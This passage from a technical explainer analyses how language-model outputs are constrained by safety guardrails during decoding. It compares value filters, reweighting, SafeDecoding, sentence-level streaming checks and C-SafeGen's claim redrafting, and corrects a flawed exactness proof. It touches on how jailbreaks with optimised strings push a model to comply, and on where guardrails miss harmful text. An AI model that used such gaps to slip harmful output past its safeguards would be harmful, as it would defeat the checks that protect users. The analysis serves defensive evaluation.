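of the replies that would have been safe, if V is exact. The proof compares how likely a prefix is among unsafe replies with how likely it is among safe ones. Averaged over safe replies, this ratio starts at 1 and tends neither to rise nor to fall as the reply gets longer. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a probability 1/k of ever reaching k. A low V corresponds to a high ratio, so few safe replies can reach a very low V.

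The same bound holds over many prompts with the average acceptance rate in place of Z, because prompts with a high Z supply more of the safe replies. If 84 percent of replies are safe, the bound is about 19 percent at c = 0.5 and 2 percent at c = 0.1. In the two-sentence example, Z is 0.5, so the bound at c = 0.5 is 100 percent, but the actual figure is 10 percent, the share of accepted replies that open with A.

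Because the proof fails when V is an estimate, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that chooses a cut-off from held-out data. They collect n safe replies from the original model and record the lowest estimated V in each. The filter would have interfered with a reply exactly when this minimum is below c. For a target rate ε, they raise c as far as possible while keeping the share of minima below c at or under

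(⌊(n + 1)ε⌋ − 1) / n

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 860 safe replies and ε = 0.05, at most 42 may have a minimum below c.

The probability that the filter interferes with a new safe reply is then at most ε, provided the new reply and the calibration replies come from the same source. This limit holds however inaccurate the estimates are, so it does not guarantee that the filter reduces harm. An estimator that gave random numbers could meet the same limit without making any reply safer. The limit is also an average over prompts, so the filter could interfere far more often on one topic than on another.

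### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using prompts from the safety datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Their estimator is a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 sampled replies to each. A Llama model judged each finished reply, and its verdict was used as the label for every token in that reply. The researchers agreed with the Llama model's verdicts on 256 of 280 replies.

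The table gives results at different target rates of interference. Without the filter, the judge rated 84 percent of replies harmless on HH-RLHF and 86 percent on BeaverTails.

| Target rate ε | HH-RLHF: unchanged | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 85% | 87% | 57% |
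| 0.25 | 64% | 90% | 48% | 69% | 86% | 56% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 94% | 45% | 48% | 90% | 56% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 93% | 51% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96% | 42% | 15% | 95% | 47% |

At the strictest limit on interference, the filter did not measurably improve safety, even though it changed about one reply in six. Since it should interfere with only about 5 percent of safe replies, most of the replies it changed were probably already unsafe. This suggests that the filter often replaced one unsafe reply with another. On HH-RLHF, the filter clearly improved safety at ε = 0.45, where it changed more than half of all replies.

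Part of the decline in helpfulness scores is what a safety filter is meant to cause, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. The harmlessness scores may overstate the filter's effectiveness, because the same Llama model supplied the training labels and graded the results.

The system slowed generation moderately. On HH-RLHF, it wrote about 69 tokens per second at ε = 0.05 and 45 at ε = 0.85. In most settings it rarely resorted to using the best of 40 failing tokens, but the rate reached 68 percent on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.85. Einbinder and colleagues advise against such a high target because it does little to preserve the model's behaviour.

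Filtering made some replies worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the original model declined and suggested reading about their history. The filtered reply began with the same wording, then started to describe how to make one. If the filter had used exact values instead of estimates and had no fallback, it could not have turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. The estimates ranked replies well but were poor as probabilities. They differed from the observed rates of safety by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, so a threshold of 0.5 on the estimate does not ensure a 50 percent chance of a safe ending.

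### Exponential and additive reweighting

Several earlier methods use the value to adjust the probability of every token instead of removing some. In exponential reweighting, the next-token distribution is

q(w|h) ∝ p(w|h) e^(λV(hw))

where ∝ means that the system rescales the results to sum to one, and λ sets the strength. This adds λV to each logit, whereas the exact rule adds log V. The difference is most important for a token with V = 0. The exact rule removes it, but exponential reweighting only makes it less likely relative to a token with V = 1, by a factor of e^λ.

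Exponential reweighting makes the smallest change to the next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence, that raises the average V of the next token to a chosen level. The filter allows only tokens whose V reaches that level. Reweighting can therefore meet its target while still sometimes choosing a token that is almost certain to lead to an output the guardrail rejects.

In the two-sentence example, a λ of about 2.75 gives the openings the same probabilities as under p_G, 0.1 and 0.9. But the unacceptable endings keep some probability at the second step, so the guardrail rejects 4.3 percent of finished replies. Raising λ to 10 almost eliminates rejected replies but reduces A to about one reply in 3,000.

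Additive scoring, introduced by a method called ARGS, takes the model's most likely next tokens and gives each the score

p(w|h) + ρV(hw)

where ρ is a weight. It then selects the token with the highest score. For example, suppose a token with probability 0.8 has V = 0.1, and one with probability 0.1 has V = 0.9. The likelier token wins if ρ is below 0.875, and the safer one wins if it is above. Since the method always takes the top score, it returns one reply per prompt instead of sampling from a distribution.

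The table applies each method to the two-sentence example, with exact values.

| Method | A, accepted | B, accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule (p_G) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value filter, c = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential, λ = 2.75 | 0.063 | 0.894 | 0.043 |
| Additive, any ρ above 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS and two versions of exponential reweighting, using the same estimates of V for all of them. The filter's replies were the most similar to the original model's. At a given level of safety, their helpfulness was comparable or better on two datasets, but the filter had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The other methods changed every reply, but two independent samples from the unmodified model would usually differ too.

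### Sensitivity to errors in V

An error in V affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas every error affects exponential reweighting. Einbinder and colleagues calculate the worst case for both when each estimate may be off by up to η. For exponential reweighting, these errors can shift the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of at most tanh(λη/2), which rises from 0 towards 1 as λη grows. With η = 0.1, this bound is 0.14 at λ = 2.75 and 0.46 at λ = 10.

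For the filter, the worst case depends on how much probability lies within η of the threshold. In the two-sentence example with c = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 are both more than η from the threshold, so the errors don't affect the choice of opening. But if A had a value of 0.45, an estimate of 0.5 would let it through, and its probability would rise from 0 to 0.5. The filter is therefore more robust when tokens are clearly good or bad, and can be less robust when many are borderline. Borderline tokens are likely when V(h) is close to c, since the values of the next tokens average to V(h).

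Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates and measured the share of harmless replies. At the highest level, the noise had twice the standard deviation of the estimates within a reply.

| Dataset | Original model | Filter, no added noise | Filter, most noise | Exponential, no added noise | Exponential, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
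| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

The filter had a higher share than exponential reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels and three datasets. Exponential reweighting used λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings tested elsewhere in the paper, at which a token with V = 1 gains only 22 percent relative to one with V = 0. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter used ε = 0.85, the setting its developers advise against. The experiment supports the claim that the filter tolerates noise, but it is weak evidence about exponential reweighting at higher strengths.

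### Contrasting the model with a safer copy

An earlier approach changes token probabilities without estimating V. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that when a jailbreak makes a model likely to begin with "Sure", words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among its most likely tokens. Their method raises the probability of these words. They first fine-tune a copy of the model, the expert, on refusals to 36 harmful requests. At each step, the system keeps only tokens that rank highly under both models, and gives each the weight

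p(w|h) + γ[p_e(w|h) − p(w|h)]

where p_e is the expert's probability and γ sets the strength. If "Sure" has probability 0.8 under the original model and 0.1 under the expert, and "Sorry" has the reverse, both get a weight of 0.45 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 1, the weights are the expert's own probabilities. On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the adjustment is small.

Xu and colleagues apply the adjustment only to the first few tokens. Using it throughout would take more computation and could make the model too cautious with ordinary users. Earlier work on jailbreaks had also shown that making a model open with agreement is often enough to get a harmful reply. They report that SafeDecoding outperformed six other defences in tests on five models and six kinds of attack.

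Nothing in this method corresponds to G or V, so it doesn't approximate p_G for any particular guardrail. It also has no direct effect on a reply that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists it among several defences that adjust token probabilities directly.

### When token-level control is still the better choice

Token masking suits strict formats because generating drafts until the guardrail accepts one can be impractically slow. In Nie and colleagues' bracket experiment, an exact sample from p_G would have taken about ten million drafts. A program that needs a valid JSON object usually benefits more from getting one quickly than from having it sampled with exactly the right probability. Masking's bias matters more if the system draws many samples to estimate the probability the model assigns to each answer.

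A token-level method can also show users the text as the model writes it, which redrafting cannot do. Blocking a reply partway leaves the user with a fragment. A value filter can avoid this by steering the reply away from text the guardrail would reject, but it cannot take back words the user has already seen. Methods that [check one sentence or claim at a time](#) fall between token-level methods and redrafting.

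An operator may also prefer the filter's distribution to p_G. In the two-sentence example, nine out of ten drafts that open with A end badly, so if the guardrail sometimes misses harmful endings, dropping A altogether may be wiser than keeping its share under p_G. The operator can still run the guardrail on the finished reply and redraft if it fails. Every reply shown then passes, but their proportions still follow the filter's distribution, not p_G.

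The case for token-level control is weaker for harm guardrails on ordinary prompts, because most first drafts pass and redrafting takes little extra computation. If every prompt in the HH-RLHF test had Z = 0.84, redrafting would take 1.19 drafts on average, although prompts with a low Z would raise that figure. Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter only with ordinary sampling and other token-level methods, so their experiments do not show whether it is better than redrafting.

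## Checking and redrafting one segment at a time

A system can also check each segment of the reply, such as a sentence or a claim, before the model writes the next one. This suits chat products, because most of them show the reply while the model is still writing it. If the guardrail runs only on the complete reply, the user either waits for all of it or reads text the guardrail hasn't checked. If it runs on every token, it judges fragments, and a long reply takes hundreds of guardrail calls. A sentence is usually enough for the guardrail to judge, and the user waits only for that sentence.

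### Releasing a reply sentence by sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a guardrail that checks a reply after each sentence. The system holds new tokens in a hidden buffer until a sentence ends. The guardrail then scores the prompt together with the whole reply so far, and the system releases the sentence if the probability of "unsafe" is below a threshold. During this check, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer.

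This overlap removes most of the delay. In Yu and colleagues' latency test, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each guardrail call took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every call would add 576 milliseconds per reply. With the overlap, the delay is only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk. At 320 tokens per second, a call takes longer than writing a chunk, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds. These figures come from replaying finished replies, not from a live service.

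Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within their first two sentences. It also flagged 7.4 percent of safe replies, with rates from about 4.5 to 15 percent on individual benchmarks. A safe reply counts as flagged if SentGuard flags any prefix of it, so longer replies have more chances to be wrongly flagged.

Much of the early detection comes from training on unfinished text. Many systems apply guardrails trained on complete outputs to partial ones, which makes them less accurate, according to *From Judgment to Interference*. Yu and colleagues' results agree. On the benchmark WildGuardTest, a version of SentGuard trained only on complete replies caught 61 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences, and adding partial replies to the training data raised this to 89 percent. On complete replies, SentGuard was barely better than the best existing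 guardrail, so its advantage is mainly that it detects unsafe replies earlier.

Some systems split the text by length instead. In an example from NVIDIA's *output rail streaming*, each chunk is 200 tokens long, and the guardrail also receives the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. Because the guardrail checks only this window rather than the whole prefix, it might accept instructions spread over 600 tokens that it would reject if it checked them together.

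When SentGuard flags a sentence, the system can stop the reply. To return a complete answer instead, it has to delete and rewrite text, which the user will notice if that text has already been shown. *CARE* (2025) describes a system that keeps the most recent tokens hidden for this reason.

### How C-SafeGen goes back and redrafts

Kang and colleagues' C-SafeGen includes an algorithm called Claim-based Stream Decoding, which treats each claim as a segment:

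1. The model writes tokens until the system detects the end of a claim.
2. The guardrail scores the whole reply up to that boundary.
3. If the reply so far passes, the system keeps the new claim and the model continues.
4. If it fails, the system deletes the new claim, returns to the last boundary, and has the model draw another claim from there.

If the guardrail rejects the first version of the fourth claim, for example, the system keeps the first three claims and rewrites only the fourth. The algorithm runs the guardrail only at claim boundaries, so a reply that stops partway through a claim ends with unchecked text. An implementation therefore needs one more check when the model stops.

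The system decides whether to go back using a threshold, α_b, in the paper's equation 7. Raising α_b makes the system more cautious. Kang and colleagues describe α_b = 1 as strict enforcement, but with that value the equation as printed appears to reject every claim, however safe its score, so the algorithm would never finish. The intended rule is probably to go back always when G = 0 and never when G = 1. Their proof relies on this rule, which is called "strict checking" below.

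### The assumption about rejected prefixes

The algorithm deletes a claim as soon as the guardrail rejects the prefix that ends with it. This rules out no acceptable reply if the guardrail would also reject every reply that begins with that prefix, which Kang and colleagues assume. Equivalently, they assume that the guardrail accepts every prefix of an accepted reply.

This assumption fails for the reply that opens with a fraudulent email and then explains how to recognise the fraud. The algorithm would delete the email before the model wrote the explanation, so it could never return that reply, even though p_G gives it a positive probability.

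The assumption fails whenever the guardrail flags a prefix of a reply but accepts the finished reply. An operator can rule this out by counting a reply as accepted only if all its prefixes pass, but this shrinks the feasible set, possibly by a lot. Yu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, Kang and colleagues' default guardrail, on unfinished replies from five benchmarks. On four of them, it flagged between 10 and 15 percent of safe replies at some prefix. On the fifth, which Yu and colleagues built from replies that include the model's reasoning, it flagged 59 percent.

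### A counterexample to the claim of exactness

According to the paper's Theorem 3, the algorithm samples exactly from p_G as long as at least one acceptable output exists. The theorem leaves out an additional step called safe resampling and relies on the assumption about rejected prefixes. The two-sentence example meets all these conditions, but the algorithm does not sample exactly from p_G there.

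Write a(h) for the probability that the model's next segment after prefix h passes the guardrail. Redrafting that segment until it passes is rejection sampling on a small scale, so it divides the probability of each acceptable segment by a(h). A complete accepted reply y therefore has the probability

q(y) = p(y) / [a(h₁) × a(h₂) × … × a(h_N)]

where h₁ to h_N are the prefixes at which its segments begin. This is the token-masking formula with segments in place of tokens, so the result equals p_G only if the product of acceptance rates is the same for every accepted reply.

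In the example, the first sentence always passes, and the second passes at a rate of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Opening | Model's probability of the accepted reply | Product of acceptance rates | Segment redrafting | Restricted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 | 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 |
| B | 0.45 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 | 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 |

The assumption about rejected prefixes holds here because the guardrail rejects only the two complete replies with unacceptable endings, and nothing follows them. The guardrail also accepts some replies, so the theorem should apply.

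Anyone can repeat the check with a coin and a ten-sided die. The coin flip determines whether a reply opens with A or B, and the die roll determines whether the second sentence is acceptable, with one passing face after A and nine after B. After a failed roll, only the die is rolled again. Because the coin flip stands, about 5,000 of 10,000 finished replies will open with A, compared with about 1,000 under p_G.

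*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the same distortion for tokens and notes that the running product is a useful signal of low-quality samples. For segments, a very small product means that the system had to force an acceptable reply from an opening that was unlikely to lead to one.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The error is in the sum over redrafts. Let u be the probability that a draft of the next segment fails, and v the probability that a draft is one particular segment and passes. As with redrafting complete replies, the chance that the system eventually returns that segment is a geometric series:

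v + uv + u²v + … = v / (1 − u)

Equation 24 in the proof has an extra factor of 1 − u in every term:

(1 − u)v + u(1 − u)v + u²(1 − u)v + … = v

The factor 1 − u is the probability that a draft passes. But v already includes passing, so Equation 24 counts acceptance twice. After A, for example, u = 0.9 and v = 0.1. Only one ending is acceptable, so the system must eventually write it. The correct probability is therefore 1, which is the value of v/(1 − u), but Equation 24 gives 0.1.

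With that error, the probabilities of the two accepted replies are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. They add up to only 0.5, but they should add up to 1 because the algorithm always finishes in this example. Equation 27 then multiplies the product by 1/α, where α is the proof's symbol for Z. This doubles the two values to 0.1 and 0.9, which match p_G exactly. However, Kang and colleagues don't derive the factor, and no step of the algorithm divides by Z. With the correct sum, the product already gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, which add up to 1.

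Kang and colleagues make the claim about reaching the desired distribution in both their NeurIPS abstract and the 2026 version of the paper. They do not appear to have published a correction or a reply to this objection.

### What survives

Under strict checking, every reply the algorithm finishes passes the guardrail, as long as the last check covers the complete text. This doesn't depend on the disputed part of the proof, or even on the assumption about rejected prefixes. If that assumption holds, the algorithm can also produce every accepted reply the model could write, though it produces them in the wrong proportions.

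The proportions can also be correct in special cases. If every reply has the same number of segments and every segment passes at the same rate, the product is the same for all accepted replies, and the algorithm samples from p_G. Equal pass rates alone are not enough if replies differ in their number of segments. Suppose each segment passes 95 percent of the time. The algorithm divides the probability of a two-segment reply by 0.95² and that of a ten-segment reply by 0.95¹⁰, so the longer reply becomes about 1.5 times as likely relative to the shorter one as under the model.

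The error is small when Z is close to one. If every prefix of an accepted reply passes, as assumed before, neither dividing by acceptance rates nor dividing by Z can lower the probability of an accepted reply. Both distributions therefore give each accepted reply at least the model's own probability. Those probabilities total Z, so the distributions can differ only in how they share out the remaining 1 − Z, and their total variation distance is at most 1 − Z. In the example the distance is 0.4, against a bound of 0.5. For an ordinary prompt with Z = 0.9995, the distance is at most 0.0005, which is too small to notice. A successful jailbreak can make Z small, and the bound is then close to one, the largest possible distance, so it is of little use.

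### Dead ends

A dead end is a prefix that the guardrail accepts but from which the model cannot reach an accepted reply, so G = 1 but the value function V is 0. Dead ends are possible even under Kang and colleagues' assumption, which is only that every continuation of a rejected prefix is also rejected.

Suppose the model in the example has a third opening, C. It opens with C 10 percent of the time and with A and B 45 percent each. The guardrail accepts C but rejects any second sentence the model can write after it. Z is now 0.45, and p_G is still 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. An algorithm that only returns to the last boundary gets stuck in one run out of ten, redrafting the second sentence forever. Rejection sampling on complete replies avoids this because it discards C along with the failed ending.

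*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes the same contrast in a setting where the only valid token sequences are those that the model's own tokenizer would produce for a text. The local method skips invalid tokens and forces the current string to finish, so it can have to keep a bad beginning, whereas rejection sampling starts again.

With an unmodified softmax, a true dead end is rare because the model can nearly always break off and decline. But if only one continuation in a million is acceptable, the system needs a million redrafts on average, which is a dead end in practice. A guardrail can help only if it forecasts how the reply will continue. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, note that streaming guardrails are commonly trained to find the earliest prefix at which a reply has already become unsafe. Such a guardrail is not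 trained to flag C, which is harmless in itself. Kavumba and colleagues favour guardrails that forecast, which could flag C before the model commits to it.

A simpler remedy is to limit the number of drafts per segment and restart the whole reply when a segment reaches the limit. This gets the system out of C. It also shifts the balance from A toward B, because runs that open with A hit the limit much more often.

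| Drafts allowed for the second sentence before a full restart | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| No limit (without C) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a limit of one, the system restarts after any rejection and the result is exactly p_G. A higher limit lets the system try more continuations of the same opening before restarting, which moves the result further from p_G.

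### The price of starting again

Restarting the whole reply after every rejection would make Theorem 3 true. If rejected prefixes never lead to accepted replies, this is equivalent to rejection sampling, except that it stops failing drafts at their first rejected segment. The model has to write more segments than if it redrafted only the rejected one, and for long replies the difference can be very large. The table gives the average number of segments the model writes to finish a ten-segment reply, if every segment passes at the same rate.

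| Pass rate per segment | Back to the last boundary | Restart at the first rejection | Restart after a complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 28.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

At a pass rate of 0.99, an operator has little reason to accept the distortion from local redrafting because restarting takes almost no extra computation, but at 0.5 local redrafting may be the only practical choice.

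The exact variant in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* avoids some of these restarts. It keeps a tree of the invalid prefixes it finds and subtracts each one's probability from those of all the shorter prefixes that lead to it. In the two-sentence example, if each unacceptable ending is a single text, the system subtracts 0.45 from A's probability of 0.5 once it has seen the unacceptable ending after A. The next draft starts from the beginning and opens with A with probability 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Once the system has also found the unacceptable ending after B, it opens with A and B in the exact proportions, 0.1 and 0.9, and every later draft is accepted. Segment redrafting removes the same endings but doesn't use them to correct the probabilities of A and B.

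The subtraction helps most when rejecting a short prefix removes a large share of the model's probability, which is common in strict formats. When a harm guardrail rejects a sentence of ordinary prose, that sentence is only one of very many possible wordings, so removing it barely changes the next draft.

Like full redrafting, these exact variants must hide the whole reply until it is finished. A larger hidden buffer is a compromise that lets the system rewrite more text, and so reverse more of its early choices, but makes the user wait longer for the first words.

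### What the experiments measured

Kang and colleagues tested their method on harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They added strings of characters optimised to make each model comply, so the tests cover cases where Z is likely to be low. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and one that the paper calls Llama-3.1-13B, although Meta released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They compared several methods, including ordinary sampling, two methods based on safety prompts, SafeDecoding, and best-of-N selection with ten drafts. Claim-based decoding had the lowest measured risk in every setting.

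They also compared its running time with that of best-of-N, which they regard as the strongest alternative.

| Method | Time per reply |
|---|---|
| Best of ten drafts | More than 40 seconds |
| Claim-based decoding | About 7 seconds |
| Claim-based decoding with caching | Less than 5 seconds |

The cache stores the model's intermediate computations for the accepted prefix, so the system can return to a boundary without processing that text again. The cache had little effect on measured risk.

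Best-of-N uses a lot of compute for a comparison method, because it writes all ten drafts even if the first is harmless. The experiments didn't include plain rejection sampling. If the ten drafts ran one after another, each took a little over four seconds. In that case, plain rejection sampling would be about as fast as the uncached method whenever it needed fewer than two drafts on average. It may well have needed more on these jailbreaks, but the experiments don't settle this.

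A more basic weakness of the risk scores is that they come from the same guardrail that filtered the text. By default, Llama Guard 3 decided which claims to reject, and the probability of "unsafe" that it gave to the finished reply was the measure of risk. Kang and colleagues used another guardrail model, ShieldGemma, in the same way for the main comparison. A method that keeps redrafting until a guardrail approves will score well with that guardrail. If the guardrail fails to recognize some harmful text, the system can release that text and the experiment will still score it as safe. The low scores therefore show that the algorithm produces text the guardrail accepts, which is a weaker result than a reduction in harm as assessed by human readers or an independent judge. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the classifier, which may be incomplete or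 biased. Their statistical bounds on the remaining risk use the same scores.

None of these experiments tests Theorem 3. A test would have to compare the proportions of different accepted replies with those from full rejection sampling, on prompts where Z is large enough to make full rejection sampling practical. Risk scores and running times would be much the same whether the algorithm returned A 10% or 50% of the time.

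## Correcting step-by-step sampling

In the two-sentence example, masking and segment redrafting both return A half the time, compared with one time in ten under p_G. A system can correct this bias if it records the factor by which sampling raises each reply's probability. Both methods make the accepted A reply ten times as probable as it was under the model, but the accepted B reply only 1.11 times as probable. If the system draws many replies and weights each by the inverse of its factor, the weighted proportions approach those of p_G.

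### Importance weights

Masking and segment redrafting divide the probability of an accepted reply by the acceptance rates on its path. The product of those rates is therefore the right correction, and it is the reply's importance weight:

w(y) = a(h₁) × a(h₂) × … × a(h_N)

Here a(h) is the chance that the model's next token or segment after prefix h is allowed. The weight is 0.1 for the A reply and 0.9 for the B reply.

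The system draws K replies and returns one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This step is called resampling. If five of ten replies open with A and five with B, the two groups have total weights of 0.5 and 4.5, so the system returns one that opens with A with probability 0.1. The average weight, here 0.5, is an unbiased estimate of Z.

Ten draws do not always split evenly, and with few draws the correction is incomplete:

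| Replies drawn, K | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of returning A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.118 | 0.101 |

A single draw gets no correction, since the system must return it. The method is exact only in the limit of many draws.

The system could sample exactly from p_G by drawing a reply, keeping it with probability w(y), and otherwise starting again. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so this method needs as many attempts as plain rejection sampling needs drafts.

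Weights also become more unequal as replies get longer. Suppose segments pass 95 percent of the time in one reply and 85 percent in another. After 20 segments, the first reply has about nine times the weight of the second. Among ten long replies, one may have nearly all the weight, which wastes most of the computation spent on the other nine.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) reduces this waste by resampling while the replies are still unfinished. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out the procedure for language models:

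1. Start K copies of an empty reply, called particles.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from a proposal q, such as the model itself or a masked version of it.
3. Compute a weight for each extended particle.
4. Draw K particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight. Promising particles get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the replies are complete, then return one according to the final weights.

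The weight for adding token s to prefix h is

[p(s|h) / q(s|h)] × [ψ(hs) / ψ(h)]

The function ψ, called a twist, scores how promising a prefix is. It equals 1 before the model has written anything and G once the reply is complete. Multiplying the weights along a path cancels every intermediate twist and leaves p(y) G(y)/q(y). With a poor twist, SMC therefore needs more particles, but it still approaches the same distribution.

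The best twist is the value function V. In the example, if 100 particles sample their first sentence from the model, about 50 start with A and 50 with B. With ψ = V, their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and resampling leaves about 10 A particles and 90 B particles. If the system masks the second sentence, the second step's weight is 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1 after A and 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1 after B, so no further correction is necessary. With a constant twist, resampling after the first sentence would correct nothing, and the whole correction would happen at the end.

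SMC also estimates Z by multiplying together the average weights from each step. This estimate is unbiased for any number of particles and any positive twist. In the example, it is about 0.5 × 1 with the best twist and 1 × 0.5 with a constant one. The formula in the paper's text includes the last step, but the pseudocode omits it, which would give an estimate of 1 with the constant twist.

### Learning the twists

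V can't feasibly be computed for a real model, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it. An earlier method, FUDGE, continues a prefix with the original model, checks the result, and trains a classifier to predict the verdict. The predictors in Einbinder and colleagues' value filter could serve as twists in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' own method, contrastive twist learning, raises the twist on prefixes of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists favour too much.

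The proposal can also use a good twist, by drawing each token with probability proportional to p(s|h) ψ(hs). This is the exact next-token rule when ψ = V and an approximation to it otherwise.

The experiments tried to produce toxic text, which helps find a model's failures but is the opposite of a guardrail's purpose. In one test, a small story-writing model had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99 percent likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts. Importance sampling with drafts from the original model generally found no such story. SMC with learned twists found them but needed many particles when it drew tokens from the original model. Drawing tokens from the twisted proposal instead cut the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made little difference.

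The next test used graded targets and measured the KL divergence, in both directions, between the target and the distribution of single, unweighted samples. It compared the twisted proposals with two methods that train a whole model: distributional policy gradient, which Kim and colleagues also used, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Toxic stories: KL(q‖target) | Toxic stories: KL(target‖q) | One-star reviews: KL(q‖target) | One-star reviews: KL(target‖q) |
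|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Contrastive twists clearly beat classifier-style twists, but on toxic stories the trained models did about as well as the contrastive twists. On a third task, filling in a missing passage, the policy gradient did much better than every kind of twist. Twists are therefore an alternative to retraining the model, but they aren't consistently better.

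These divergences can be measured only because the paper also shows how to bound log Z from above and below. SMC's estimate of Z is unbiased, so its logarithm is too low on average and gives a lower bound. Running SMC with one exact sample from the target among the particles, and forcing that sample to survive each resampling step, gives an upper bound. If the two bounds nearly meet, the SMC output is close to the target. An operator with even one accepted reply from plain rejection sampling could use this check on p_G.

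The same group later used a learned proposal to change the model itself. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the model generates it, so this training signal fades as training succeeds and bad texts become rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to generate texts that are likely under the main model but earn a low reward. RePULSe corrects these samples with importance weights, then lowers their probability in the main model.

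In a toy test, the small model DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. With standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward. RePULSe uses about twice as many samples per training step, so the experimenters ran it for half as many steps. It does not target p_G and, like other training methods, cannot rule out bad texts entirely.

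### Sampling a masked token without testing the vocabulary

SMC with a masked proposal needs the acceptance rate a(h) at every step. Adding up the probabilities of all allowed tokens gives a(h) exactly, but can require checking more than 100,000 tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* presents a method that avoids most of these checks. It draws a token from the model and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again from the rest. The token that passes has exactly the distribution that masking would give.

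To estimate a(h), the system goes on drawing until a token passes a second time, still without the tokens it has removed. With ρ for the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first pass, and n for the number of failures in both rounds, the estimate is

â(h) = (1 − ρ) / (n + 1)

We can check this on the second sentence after A, where the acceptable ending has probability 0.1 and the unacceptable one 0.9. If the system draws the acceptable ending twice in a row (probability 0.01), the estimate is 1. If it draws the acceptable ending and then the unacceptable one before drawing the acceptable one again (probability 0.09), the estimate is 1/2. If it draws the unacceptable ending first (probability 0.9), the estimate is 0.1/2 = 0.05. The average is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.1, the acceptable ending's true probability. SMC remains correct in the limit when it uses unbiased estimates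 like this one in place of exact rates.

The researchers used versions of Llama 3.1 8B to test the method on database queries, JSON documents, formal descriptions of a planning goal, drug-like molecules and text patterns. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on how drug-like they are.

| Task | Model alone | Masking, no correction | Ten complete drafts, invalid ones discarded | SMC with drafts from the model, ten particles | Adaptive method with SMC, five particles |
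|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.866 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.549 | 0.568 |
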